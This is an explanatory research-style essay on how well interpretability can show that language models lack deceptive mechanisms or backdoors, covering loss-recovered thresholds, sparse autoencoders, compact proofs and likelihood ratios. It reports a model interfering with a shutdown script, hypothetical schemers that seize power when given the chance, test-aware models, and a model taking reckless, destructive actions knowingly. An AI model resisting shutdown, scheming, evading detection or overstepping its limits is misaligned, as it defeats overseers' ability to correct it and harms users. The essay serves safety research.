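How small the unexplained share of the loss must be depends on the claim. Researchers might claim that a model contains a particular bad mechanism. They might claim that it lacks one they can describe in advance, such as a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase. Or they might claim that it contains no bad mechanisms, including ones nobody has thought of.

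The size of the unexplained share hardly matters for showing that a mechanism exists. If changing one internal signal reliably changes whether a model deceives its user, that result holds however much of the network remains unexplained. Sometimes researchers can explain a behaviour without looking inside the model at all. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a model that interfered with a script meant to shut it down. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its ten maths problems. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting.

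To show that a known mechanism is absent, researchers have to check everywhere it could be. Nanda gave the example of an experiment that edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, after which the model gave train directions to Rome. But such an edit can add a new record without deleting the old one. The new record can be so strong that if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome". A researcher who found the new record and stopped looking could wrongly conclude that the true location was gone. In the same way, a model that seems to have forgotten how to make biological weapons may still store the knowledge.

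The claim that a model contains no bad mechanism is the hardest to support, and requiring the unexplained share of the loss to be tiny seems most natural for this claim.

### Would a gap of almost zero be enough?

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and an explanation that omits this behaviour predicts that token 10 nats worse. The average loss rises by

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001 \text{ nats}$$

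If the model's loss is 2 nats and the baseline's is 7, an omission that adds 0.00001 nats of loss leaves the explanation recovering 99.9998 percent of the 5-nat gap. A threshold of 99.9 percent would allow 500 omissions of this size.

The test text might not contain the behaviour at all. A sample of 17,931 predictions, the number Delisle and Tan scored for Llama-3.1-8B, would have a 1.8 percent chance of including it at least once. Researchers would need about 3 million tokens for a 95 percent chance. If the behaviour did occur, a gap of 10 nats on a single token would stand out, so they should check the largest individual gaps as well as the average.

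Some dangerous behaviour would add nothing to the unexplained loss. For example, a model might act as a helpful assistant unless it has a real opportunity to seize power. On any text without such an opportunity, the explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would recover 100 percent of the loss. To rule out this behaviour from the loss recovered alone, researchers would need to show that the unexplained loss is zero on every possible input, which nobody can measure.

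Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that if people understand an explanation that scores 99.9 percent, and a test such as causal scrubbing confirms that it matches the network, they probably understand almost everything interesting that the model learned in training. In typical stories about deceptive models, the model reasons on a fairly large share of inputs about whether to deceive, even if it rarely acts on that reasoning. An explanation this complete would probably have to include the reasoning, and a person could then read it. An explanation such as "it acts as a helpful assistant" describes only behaviour, so it would not show that reasoning.

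Greenblatt grants that the missing 0.1 percent could still be the part that matters. The model could also contain something that didn't come from ordinary training, such as a deliberately inserted backdoor.

Even a complete explanation might not rule out scheming. In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt imagined that researchers had turned a model into a huge program whose variables all made sense and had roughly the expected effect when changed. They could follow any small piece of it, but the pieces might still combine to produce scheming in a way nobody foresaw. He thought researchers could exclude this only if the program were very cleanly organised, which he considered very unlikely. This was one reason he doubted that interpretability would ever shift his odds against deception more than tenfold.

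### Readable dictionaries from random networks

Researchers can also get good scores from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

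For 100 entries from each SAE, a language model explained what the entry responds to. The researchers then marked tokens in some passages, and a language model used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the larger models, explanations of entries from the random networks scored about as well as those of entries from the trained ones. The SAEs often reconstructed the activations with similar accuracy too.

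Loss recovered avoids this problem only because it is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the SAE. Heap and colleagues did find that entries in the later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range of tokens than entries in random networks, which mostly respond to one token or a handful. One would expect this if the later-layer entries represent more abstract things.

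Even the modest claim that a mechanism exists needs more than a label that scores well. An entry labelled "deception" might respond only to the word "deceive", and its label would still score well. To show that the entry has something to do with deceiving people, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also compare against a random network, because a score that a random network can match is not evidence of a learned mechanism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied a similar control to the SAEs themselves, and found that SAEs partly frozen at random values did only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones when classifying text with five entries at a time.

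### Explaining only the parts or tasks that matter

Greenblatt considered several ways interpretability might be useful without explaining 99 percent of a whole model, and raised an objection to each. One was to find the components relevant to safety and explain more than 98 percent of what they do. He objected that it seems very hard to explain them so precisely without also understanding the other components, which supply their inputs.

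Researchers also have to choose which components to measure. If they know that a backdoor must act through a certain set of attention heads, a small gap on those heads is good evidence that the backdoor is absent, but little evidence about a mechanism somewhere else. So this approach suits a claim about a known mechanism much better than a claim that nothing is wrong anywhere.

Another option was the test on tasks that the previous model mostly fails. Greenblatt expected this test to be very hard to pass. An explanation that preserved 80 percent of the new model's advantage would let researchers study how the model uses a new ability, but it would not cover the remaining 20 percent or mechanisms that the task doesn't use.

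### Ruling out a mechanism without understanding the rest

Developers can already rule out a good deal of problematic thinking by reading a model's written reasoning, even with little understanding of the network that produced it. Greenblatt considered whether reading a dictionary's entries might do the same. He worried that there is no particular reason for the part the dictionary misses to be harmless. He still thought the idea somewhat plausible and wanted researchers to test it as soon as possible.

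One participant suggested a test that starts by training a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code. Researchers who don't know the rule would then try to discover it from the model's internals and write an example that triggers it. Another participant thought this might be feasible with good sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by looking for surprising connections to a feature for sadness.

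If researchers repeated the exercise with many hidden rules, they would learn how often their methods find one. If they found 19 out of 20, then a failed search for the same kind of rule in a new model would be real evidence that the model has no such rule, even if their explanation recovered only a modest share of the loss.

It is hard to make the planted rules resemble the real danger. Rules planted with only simple training methods may be much easier to find than scheming that arose naturally, so the measured success rate could be much too high. It could also be much too low if the people planting the rules may use any method, because they can then optimise the model against the interpretability tools and hide something the tools would otherwise have caught.

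### Turning a search into a likelihood ratio

Shlegeris suggests asking how strongly the evidence favours safety instead of setting one threshold. This requires an estimate of the probability $d$ that an investigation would catch an unsafe model. If the investigation never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by $1/(1-d)$. Greenblatt's tenfold limit corresponds to a 90 percent chance of catching a deceptive model.

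The success rate may depend less on the total share explained than on how widely a mechanism is spread. Suppose researchers explain a random share $c$ of a model's components, signs of scheming are visible in $m$ of the components, and researchers recognise each sign they examine with probability $r$. If these events are independent, the chance of finding at least one sign is approximately

$$d = 1-(1-cr)^m$$

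If researchers have explained 20 percent of a model's components ($c$), scheming would be visible in 10 components ($m$), and they recognise every sign they see, their chance of detecting it ($d$) is 89 percent. Finding nothing would then favour safety by a factor of about 9, even though 80 percent of the components remain unexplained. If they recognise only one sign in ten, $d$ falls to 18 percent and the factor to 1.2. If scheming is visible in only one component, the factor is 1.25 even with perfect recognition.

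Nanda expected deception to consist of many small and subtle features, which would increase $m$ but reduce $r$. Nobody has good estimates of either for a naturally deceptive model, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on $m$ and $r$.

A small loss gap isn't evidence of safety by itself, because a safe model and a deceptive one could have equally small gaps. The gap can support a larger estimate of $d$ if it shows that the explanation covers the computations where a sign of scheming would appear.

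Likelihood ratios also help identify evidence that sounds reassuring but isn't. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes this objection to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 Opus, which describes the company's safety tests: if the model were deceptive and misaligned, "wouldn't you have observed the same things ..." To the extent that the answer is yes, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however many tests the developer ran.

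### Explaining a deliberately degraded model

Dmitry Vaintrob has proposed choosing explicitly how precise an explanation should be, then degrading the network to that precision before explaining it. Nobody wants an account of every accidental detail in a network's parameters, but a table of which words tend to follow which recovers most of the loss and explains nothing interesting. An explanation should aim for a level between the two.

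Researchers can find a nearby network with a chosen, higher loss by starting from the trained parameters, alternating between small steps that reduce the loss and random changes, and adjusting the amount of randomness. This tends to destroy whatever takes up a lot of the network's capacity but improves the loss only slightly, such as a memorised quotation from an obscure story. More general mechanisms should survive. If an explanation recovers all of the degraded network's loss, it is complete at that level of precision. The procedure takes more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it.

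Vaintrob suggests choosing the level by comparing generations of models. If researchers could degrade a new model to the loss of a much older one and it still did well on olympiad mathematics, they could study its mathematical ability in a simpler network. They could study a dangerous ability the same way if it survived the degradation.

A partial explanation is much less helpful for showing that something is absent. A backdoor with a rare trigger takes up some capacity and barely affects the average loss, so it could be among the first things to disappear when the network is degraded. Researchers might then explain the degraded network completely and learn nothing about the backdoor in the model that people use.

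Vaintrob has other doubts about the method. Fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably, which makes a natural level hard to define for a finished assistant. The procedure will probably weaken many unwanted mechanisms without removing them, and loss may not be the best measure of precision.

### Proving a bound on performance

All of these approaches estimate what the unexplained part does, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) assumed the worst about it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Each model's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

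The researchers used this explanation to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy. Wherever a proof left out part of the computation, they assumed that part took whatever value would lower accuracy the most. This resembles ablation, except that the omitted part is replaced with the most harmful value instead of zero, an average or a random sample.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
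|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into its three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Separating the paths made the proof require about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and lowered the proved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Among proofs of the same type that required less computation, the proved limits were tighter for models that the explanation matched more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

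The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors can add up in a proof even when they don't in the network. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network. They leave to future work the possibility of replacing the worst case with an argument about the typical case.

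These proofs also concern average performance, so a guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. In principle, the same method could prove a limit on how often a model does something dangerous. But someone would first have to define that behaviour formally, which is much harder for deception than for picking the wrong number. The limit would also have to be below one in a million to rule out the rare behaviour in the earlier calculation.

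### The turn to partial understanding in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2025 essay that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks and characterise what dangerous knowledge the models have. Both goals require nearly complete coverage.

Nanda responded in May 2025 with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He no longer believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and he recommended combining several imperfect methods. He thought interpretability would be valuable among them partly because its mistakes differ from those of other tests. Two methods that each give a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety give a combined ratio of 9 if their errors are independent, and a lower one if the same deception would fool both.

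Shlegeris agreed with most of the post and said he had been dismayed by the "continuing unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability as a safety strategy. He added that interpretability doesn't obviously help with convincing other people that a model is deceptive, or with safely using a model that developers already know to be scheming. One commenter disagreed about convincing people, and thought that if concepts from advanced bioengineering were active while a model wrote a cake recipe, that could be persuasive evidence that something was wrong.

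At the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from trying to understand models completely and, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, urged other researchers with the same goals to do the same. In a talk about the change, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on models' awareness of being tested, in which simply steering the activations worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can steer activations without explaining most of the model.

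One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* criticized the change, arguing that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. An interpretability researcher at OpenAI also continued to argue for the ambitious approach in a personal capacity. This is a reasonable case for pursuing complete understanding as research, but it doesn't give a developer evidence about a model it wants to release now.

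Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) uses partial interpretability evidence in an argument that doesn't depend on explaining any particular share of the loss. The report covers Claude Mythos Preview, then available only within the company and to selected customers. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. The evidence came mostly from behavioural tests, monitoring during training and use, experience with earlier models, and security measures. Anthropic also said it was reassured by "the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it had done on recent models.

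Finding that something is present in a model can be useful even if most of the model remains unexplained, and several of Anthropic's interpretability findings are of this kind. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company's tools detected unwritten suspicion of being tested in about 29 percent of Mythos Preview's transcripts from behavioural tests. This weakens the behavioural evidence, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. In a later system card, for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

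Anthropic also made a much stronger claim. Its April assessment concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as a post from Redwood Research notes. Anthropic supported this by arguing that the assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued misaligned goals. This argument concerns the success rate $d$ and rests on the whole set of tests, of which interpretability was a small part.

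The argument works less well for behaviour that appears only occasionally. Anthropic identified rare misaligned actions as the main risk from bad behaviour that a model acquires in its first stage of training or through accidental generalisation. The company expected it to be rare, but possible, for a situation that triggers such an action to also be one where the action could do serious harm. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).
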